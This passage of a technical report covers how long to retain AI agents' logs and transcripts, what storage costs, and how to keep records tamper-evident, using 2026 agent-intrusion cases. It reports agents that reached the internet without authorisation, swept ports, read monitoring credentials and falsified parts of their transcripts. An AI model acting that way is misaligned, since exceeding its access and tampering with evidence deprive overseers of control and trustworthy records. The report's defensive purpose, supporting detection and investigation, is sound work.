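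These arguments are partly about different copies of the transcripts. A firm that wants to investigate its own agents can store the transcripts itself and still ask the provider to delete the provider's copy. The arguments do conflict over the provider's ability to see misuse that the customer cannot, and the companies have tried several compromises.

Under what it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI keeps only what its classifiers flag. It reserves the right to impose this on particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. This exposes far less data, but a later search can't find anything the classifiers missed. If Anthropic had kept only flagged transcripts from its hacking evaluations, it would have had none from the first three incidents.

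Providers can also keep a safety score without the text of the conversation. Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers under zero retention, and it keeps the scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. An investigator could learn from these scores that an account behaved suspiciously in March, but not which files the agent copied. OpenAI confirms that its records of administrative changes, such as new access keys, are also kept under zero retention. These records could help show when an account was stolen.

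Under another option, OpenAI stores content in encrypted form and lets only machines read it. OpenAI also reserves the right to require this option for particular models and customers. It may then keep flagged content and a sample of requests, so a later search could find a violation the classifier missed only if the sample included it. No OpenAI employee may look at the stored content unless the law requires it, which makes it harder to tell real misuse from a false alarm.

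Storing logs with the customer preserves the most evidence without giving the provider a copy, but it gives the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If a firm has nobody on duty at the weekend, detection can take up to 64 hours longer, however quickly Anthropic's monitor works. If an attacker spreads an operation over several customers' accounts, each customer stores only part of the evidence, which may make the parts harder to connect.

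A firm that chooses this option should keep the logs in a separate cloud account that none of its agents can access, and set its own retention period instead of assuming that the provider's 30 days are enough.

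## How long should agent logs be kept, and in what kind of storage?

For most firms that run agents, 18 months is a reasonable time to keep logs, with the latest year readable immediately and the rest in an archive that takes up to 12 hours to open. A firm that writes 100 GB of logs a day would pay about $330 a month for this at current list prices. There is little evidence for the exact number of months, because few agent intrusions have public dates. Because deletion is permanent and archive storage is cheap, a firm in doubt should choose the longer period, within the limits that privacy law and contracts set.

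### Deriving the two periods

A schedule needs two numbers: F, the days that records spend in fast storage, and R, the total days before deletion. Fast storage should cover most discoveries, and total retention should cover the slowest discovery that the firm wants to be able to reconstruct:

F ≥ Lₚ + I

R ≥ Lₘₐₓ + I

Here Lₚ is a high percentile of detection latency (at the 80th percentile, four in five intrusions are detected sooner), Lₘₐₓ is the longest detection latency to plan for, and I is again the investigation time. The conditions use different latencies because investigators must wait some hours for the archive if an intrusion is older than F, but lose the evidence if it is older than R.

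Of the five 2026 cases with a usable latency, four were discovered within 114 days. Adding 30 days for an investigation gives an F of 144 days. The slowest took up to 242 days to discover, but some human intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to plan for discoveries after as long as 18 months, or about 540 days. An R of 540 days is enough if the firm suspends deletion as soon as it recognises an intrusion. If it doesn't, R must also cover the investigation, so a 60-day investigation raises it to 600 days.

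Fast access to logs matters most while an agent is still active. To stop it, responders need to know which credentials it holds and which machines it has reached, and logs from the last few days usually show this. Logs from months earlier show how the intrusion began, and responders can often wait until the next morning to read them.

### What the schedule costs

Let V be the daily volume of logs in gigabytes and A the days in the archive, which is R − F. Once the store is full, so that each day's deletions match each day's new records, the monthly storage bill is

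V × (F × fast price + A × archive price),

with both prices per gigabyte per month. The firm also pays to retrieve archived records and, in some products, for the data that each search scans.

The table gives AWS's list prices for its Northern Virginia region in September 2026. The retrieval times come from AWS's *Understanding archive retrieval options*.

| Storage class | Price per GB per month | Time to open | Retrieval price per GB | Minimum billed period |
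|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Standard | $0.023 | Milliseconds | None | None |
| Glacier Instant Retrieval | $0.004 | Milliseconds | $0.03 | 90 days |
| Glacier Flexible Retrieval | $0.0036 | 1–5 minutes, 3–5 hours or 5–12 hours | $0.03, $0.01 or free | 90 days |
| Glacier Deep Archive | $0.00099 | Within 12 or 48 hours | $0.02 or $0.0025 | 180 days |

Suppose a firm writes 100 GB of logs a day and keeps them for 540 days, or 54,000 GB in total. It keeps the logs it needs to reach quickly in S3 Standard and the rest in Deep Archive, which AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* calls the cheapest storage in the cloud.

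| | 90 days fast | 365 days fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fast storage | 9,000 GB, $207 a month | 36,500 GB, $840 a month |
| Archive | 45,000 GB, $45 a month | 17,500 GB, $17 a month |
| Total | $252 a month | $857 a month |
| Restoring the whole archive within 12 hours | $900 | $350 |
| Restoring the whole archive within 48 hours | $113 | $44 |

Keeping logs in fast storage for the longer period costs $605 more a month, or about $7,300 a year. The difference is similar at the prices in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, where the shorter period costs about $234 a month and the longer one about $751.

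Each extra month of total retention adds only about $3 to the monthly bill, because the additional 3,000 GB sits in Deep Archive. An extra month of fast storage adds about $66, after subtracting what the same records would have cost in the archive. A firm can therefore extend total retention by almost two years for the price of one more month of fast storage. Archiving is affordable even for a very large collection. At an assumed 2 MB each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would fill 962 TB and cost about $950 a month in Deep Archive.

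The savings from the shorter fast period also depend on how often the firm searches old records. When it restores archived files, it pays for both the archived version and a temporary copy charged at the S3 Standard price, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. Restoring everything from days 91 to 365 for a week would cost about $216 with 48-hour retrieval and $698 with 12-hour retrieval. The firm would have to do this nearly three times a month with 48-hour retrieval, or almost once a month with 12-hour retrieval, before 365 days of fast storage became cheaper.

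A better compromise is to keep the first 90 days in S3 Standard, the next 275 in Glacier Instant Retrieval and the last 175 in Deep Archive. This costs $334 a month and keeps a full year of logs immediately readable, which covers both the 144 days derived above and the slowest of the 2026 cases. It costs $83 a month more than the 90-day schedule, whereas keeping the full year in S3 Standard would cost $605 more. However, searching all 27,500 GB in Instant Retrieval would cost $825, so a firm that does this every month would do better with S3 Standard.

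### Costs that the storage price leaves out

Files in S3 open in milliseconds, but an analyst needs a separate program to search them. A log service includes search and charges for it. According to SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion [Part 1]*, Amazon's log service CloudWatch costs $0.50 per gigabyte to take logs in, $0.03 per gigabyte a month to store them and $0.005 per gigabyte scanned to search them.

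With CloudWatch as the fast store, the same two schedules cost about $1,815 and $2,612 a month. Ingesting the logs accounts for $1,500 of each, whatever the retention period. CloudWatch also compresses what it stores, so actual storage charges should be lower. A firm that wants to spend less on such a service should first review which records it sends there, since shortening F saves much less.

Searches can become the larger expense during an investigation. Searching the full store once costs $45 if it holds 90 days of logs and $183 if it holds 365. If an AI model investigating an incident runs 200 such searches, the bill is $9,000 or $36,500. Limiting each search to a few days or a single agent reduces the bill in proportion.

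Storing logs as many small files also raises the cost. For every file in Deep Archive, AWS bills an extra 8 KB at the S3 Standard price and 32 KB at the archive price. If the firm saved its logs as 10 KB files, its 45,000 GB archive would hold 4.5 billion files, and these extra charges would raise the archive bill from $45 to about $1,015 a month. AWS also charges for each file moved into the archive.

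Small files would also slow down an investigation. AWS accepts 1,000 restore requests per second from a customer, so requesting all 4.5 billion files would take 52 days. If the same logs were packed into 100 MB files, they would need only 450,000 requests, which would take under eight minutes. AWS can restore one to two petabytes a day, so the volume of data, 45,000 GB (0.045 petabytes), would not be an obstacle.

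Deep Archive bills every file for at least 180 days. A schedule that keeps logs in fast storage for 365 days leaves only 175 for the archive, so the firm pays for five days it doesn't use. That adds about 50 cents a month here, but a firm that archives records for only a month would pay six times the price it expected.

### Four schedules against the 2026 cases

The cases that took about three and seven months to discover can be used to test common retention periods. In one of them, OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote to its package server to 07:59 UTC on 20 April, well before they first reached the internet. The decisive alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. Under a retention period of exactly 90 days, a log entry about that file would have been deleted about four hours before the alert.

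The table assumes that the firm deletes records on schedule up to the discovery. "Left" is the time investigators would have had between the discovery and the expiry of the earliest record.

| Earliest evidence, with its age at discovery | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first file on the package server (90 days) | Lost | Lost by four hours | Kept, 90 days left | Kept, 275 days left |
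| Anthropic, April incident (85–114 days) | Lost | Kept only if from 25 April or later | Kept, 66–95 days left | Kept, 251–280 days left |
| Anthropic, January incident (182–242 days) | Lost | Lost | Lost by 2–62 days | Kept, 123–183 days left |

A 30-day retention period fails every test, and a 90-day period fails nearly every one. The choice between 180 and 365 days depends on one incident from January, so the 2026 cases alone give only weak support for keeping logs a full year. The longer intrusions by humans strengthen the case for a full year.

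Five cases are too few to estimate the 90th percentile reliably. If cases are independent, the slowest of n cases reaches the true 90th percentile with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five cases. A firm would need 29 cases to be 95% sure that its slowest one had reached the 90th percentile.

For the same reason, the success of the 365-day schedule is weak evidence. All five cases with a usable latency fall within it, but a schedule that lost 45% of all intrusions would still keep five out of five about 5% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 2026 cases are related to one another and an intrusion older than a company's retention period can't appear among them.

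A firm can collect better evidence from its own investigations. Each time it discovers an unauthorised action, however minor, it can note the age of the oldest record the investigation needed. After 29 such cases, it would have a usable estimate of the 90th percentile of these ages, at least for the kinds of violation it can detect. Until then, it has to rely on figures from other organisations.

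### What guides and products set by default

Published advice and product defaults range from two weeks to many years, and the shortest periods often apply to the records that explain an agent's behaviour. AWS's guidance on agents recommends using operational logs to investigate incidents and keeping them for 30 to 90 days, which is too short to pass nearly all of the tests above. A firm that follows this guidance should classify its tool-call logs and transcripts as compliance logs, which are kept for one to seven years, rather than as operational or debugging logs.

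Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, sets longer minimums for most records. The minimum is three years for audit log entries, policy decisions and approvals, five years for incident reports, and the agent's lifetime plus three years for records of its identity. Session traces and snapshots have a minimum of only 90 days. If a firm stores an agent's reasoning only in those and deletes them after 90 days, it will still have the list of actions when a problem is discovered after seven months, but not the reasoning.

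The toolkit moves records to cold storage after one year and keeps an index for finding them. One year of fast access is long for bulky records, but it matches the three-tier schedule above. The toolkit's legal references need checking, because it cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act for the six-month minimum, which is in Articles 19 and 26.

Microsoft Purview records activity in a firm's Microsoft 365 accounts. *Control 1.7*, a guide for US financial firms, reports that Purview keeps records of non-user activity for a fixed period of one year, a limit it attributes to Microsoft's overview of the service. Non-user activity covers automated accounts, system events and applications, including agents that sign in under their own identity. According to the guide, a customer can't extend the limit, even with the licence that allows ten years for human users.

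According to Microsoft's page on retention policies, Purview by default keeps email, file-sharing and sign-in records for one year and other records for 180 days, and customers can change the 180-day period. These defaults cover only activity by users with certain licences, which fits the guide's distinction between people and automated accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) confirms the 180-day default and the ten-year maximum, and its own security manual recommends keeping certain logs for at least seven years. The guide is the source for the fixed one-year period for non-user records, so a firm should confirm it with Microsoft before relying on it.

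Giving each agent a separate identity makes its actions easier to trace, but if the limit is as the guide describes, the agent's logs then count as non-user records and expire after a year. An agent that borrows an employee's account might leave records that last ten years. A firm can keep the separate identities and still retain the records for longer by exporting them continuously to a store it controls. Exporting them once a year would be risky, because a single failed transfer could lose months of records.

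For Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the Purview log records who used which agent, when, and which files it opened, but not the text of the prompts and answers. Microsoft stores that text separately, so exporting the log does not preserve it, and the firm has to set a retention period for it as well.

CloudWatch, by contrast, keeps logs indefinitely until the customer sets a period, according to the cost-management company CloudZero. CloudZero suggests 30 days for most operational logs and 90 or 365 days for critical audit logs. Indefinite retention protects evidence, but the storage bill grows every month, and someone trying to cut it may choose a short period without asking the security team.

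### Different periods for different records

A firm can improve on a single retention schedule by treating small and bulky records differently. Account logs and tool-call logs are small, and investigators need them first, to find out such things as which agent used a stolen credential and when. Transcripts are bulky, and investigators mostly read them after using the smaller logs to identify which runs matter.

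The schedule below divides the 100 GB a day in an invented but plausible way.

| Record | Daily volume | S3 Standard | Instant Retrieval | Deep Archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and tool-call logs | 2 GB | 540 days | – | – | 540 days |
| Network and host logs | 18 GB | 90 days | 275 days | 175 days | 540 days |
| Transcripts with chain of thought | 80 GB | 90 days | 275 days | 175 days | 540 days |

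This costs about $352 a month, only $18 more than treating all logs alike, and lets an analyst search 18 months of account and tool-call logs without restoring anything. If a law or contract requires the firm to keep one type of record longer, or privacy rules require it to delete transcripts sooner, it can change that row alone.

Archived transcripts need a searchable index, kept in fast storage, with a short entry for each transcript. A useful entry gives the run's ID, its start and end times, the model, the accounts and tools it used, the outside addresses it contacted, and the full transcript's location in the archive. If each transcript is 2 MB and each entry 2 KB, the index for a 45,000 GB archive takes up 45 GB and costs about a dollar a month.

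Suppose an investigator learns that an agent contacted a certain paste site last winter. The index shows that 40 of the 22.5 million archived transcripts contain that address, so the investigator restores only those. The restore comes to 80 MB, or somewhat more if the firm has packed several transcripts into each file, and costs almost nothing. Without an index, the firm would have to restore the whole archive, which would cost hundreds of dollars. Either way, the wait is up to 12 hours in Deep Archive.

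AWS offers a built-in version of this. Customers can attach up to 1 MB of notes to a stored file, and AWS can collect the notes in a searchable table. AWS bills the notes at the S3 Standard price even when the file is in an archive.

An index helps only with searches that its designer anticipated. An index of outside addresses would have helped with Anthropic's second search, whose first stage looked for signs of internet access, but it would not help a firm find every run in which an agent had reasoned about deceiving its evaluator. The firm would have to restore the transcripts and have a model read them. It could then add the model's findings to the index to make the next search cheaper.

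AWS also recommends that each log entry include the agent's reason for its decision in a fixed field. The small, long-lived log would then keep a short reason after the full transcript is deleted. This is a poor substitute for the transcript, because a summary may omit the planted instruction that caused the action. AWS advises removing personal data before an entry is stored. Replacing names with consistent codes is better than leaving them blank, because investigators can still tell that two entries concern the same customer.

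### Stopping deletion when something looks wrong

A deletion hold is an instruction that suspends the deletion of chosen records until someone lifts it. A hold saves more records if it starts earlier. OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to the company's agents on 27 June, 22 days before the decisive alert on 19 July. Under a 90-day policy, a hold placed on 27 June would have saved every record from 29 March onwards, including any entry about the file of 20 April. A hold placed after the alert would have been hours too late to save any such entry.

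A hold cannot restore records that a firm has already deleted. With a 30-day retention policy, even a hold on 27 June would have saved only records from 28 May onwards, two days after the agents first reached the internet.

A firm should therefore place a hold when it suspects an unauthorised action, without waiting to confirm one. A false alarm adds little to the storage bill. If the firm that logs 100 GB a day suspends deletion for 60 days, it stores an extra 6,000 GB in Deep Archive, for about $6 a month. A monitoring system could place a hold automatically with every severe alert, and a person could lift it once the investigation rules out an intrusion.

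At first the hold should cover every system that might have relevant records, and responders can narrow it later. Several kinds of record need separate action:

- Logs that overwrite their oldest entries when full, which have no deletion schedule to suspend. Someone has to copy them.
- Records inside temporary sandboxes, which disappear with the machine.
- Copies at model providers and other suppliers, who need a request from the firm.
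- Records due to move from fast storage to the archive. Deletion is no danger here, but the move could add 12 hours to the investigation.

Under Microsoft's policy, a legal hold, such as one for a lawsuit, lasts until someone releases it, while an investigation hold lasts until one year after the investigation ends. The extra year is useful because later discoveries can reopen a case, as when OpenAI's July investigation led it back to events in May. However, if nobody formally closes an investigation, the hold would keep customers' data indefinitely, so each hold needs an owner and a review date.

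The same policy asks firms to record every deletion, including what was deleted, when and by whom, and to keep that record for a year. Investigators can use these records to tell a scheduled deletion from one by an intruder. One year is too short for a firm that plans for discovering unauthorised actions after 18 months. Deletion records take up little space, so the firm can keep them for at least as long as the logs it keeps longest.

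### Keeping stored records intact

An agent with enough access could alter or delete the evidence of its own actions, so the most important protection is a write path that it can't reach. The harness or the machine sends each log entry to a collector in a separate account, and the collector accepts new entries but offers no way to change or remove old ones. Credentials that would allow such changes are never on any machine that agents use. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors, so the security software's own accounts need this separation too.

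An agent that controls a machine could still stop it from sending entries. The collector should therefore number the entries from each machine and raise an alert when a number is missing or when a busy machine stops sending entries.

Write-once storage protects records even from people and programs with access to the store. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has a compliance mode in which not even the account's administrator can delete a file or shorten its retention period before the period ends. This prevents both accidental and malicious deletion, but it also stops the firm from deleting data it stored by mistake. If a fault fills the log with 10,000 GB of useless entries, the firm pays to store them for the full period.

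A locked file also conflicts with a customer's request for erasure. One solution is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. To erase a customer's records, the firm destroys their key, which leaves the records in the file but makes them unreadable. The firm has to protect the keys as carefully as the logs, because an intruder could destroy the evidence by destroying the keys.

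Hash chains make changes visible, whoever makes them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁).

Here is a chain of three entries. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters, while real ones from SHA-256 have 64.

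| Entry | Record | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00, agent opens the sales report | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 12:01, agent reads the customer database | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 12:02, agent ends its session | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to "agent reads the sales database". Its fingerprint is now 5f03, but entry 3 still contains b94a, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. The intruder could also recalculate entry 3, but then the last fingerprint would no longer be 20d7. If the firm had sent 20d7 to an outside party at 12:05, that copy would not match the altered log.

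Without that outside copy, a chain offers little protection against an intruder who can rewrite all of it. It also doesn't show whether the latest entries have been deleted, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. With outside copies, an intruder can change only the entries written since the last copy without being noticed, so a firm that sends a copy every hour risks at most the last hour of entries.

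To check one entry in a long chain against the last fingerprint, an auditor has to recalculate every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this. It takes the fingerprint of each entry separately, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one remains, called the root. For the same three records:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃).

An auditor who wants to check entry 3 needs only that entry, h₁₂ and a trusted copy of the root. With a million entries, the auditor needs only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. If a company's agent broke into another firm's systems, the company could use this method to hand over only the entries that concern the victim and prove that they belong to the original log.

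Both methods also work with a deletion schedule. When the firm deletes a transcript, it can keep the fingerprint so that the remaining entries can still be verified. For a chain, it needs to keep only the fingerprint of the last deleted entry as the new starting point. The firm can also test stored files for damage by having AWS recalculate their fingerprints, which costs $0.004 per gigabyte, or $36 for the 9,000 GB in S3 Standard.

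All these methods protect a record only after it is written. If an entry is false when it reaches the collector, write-once storage preserves it and the hash chain confirms only that nobody has changed it since. Greenblatt reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

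The schedule above keeps network and host logs for as long as the transcripts, because investigators need them to check a doubtful transcript. If a firm deleted its network and host logs after 30 days but kept its transcripts for 540, it would have 17 months of transcripts that it could no longer check against those logs.
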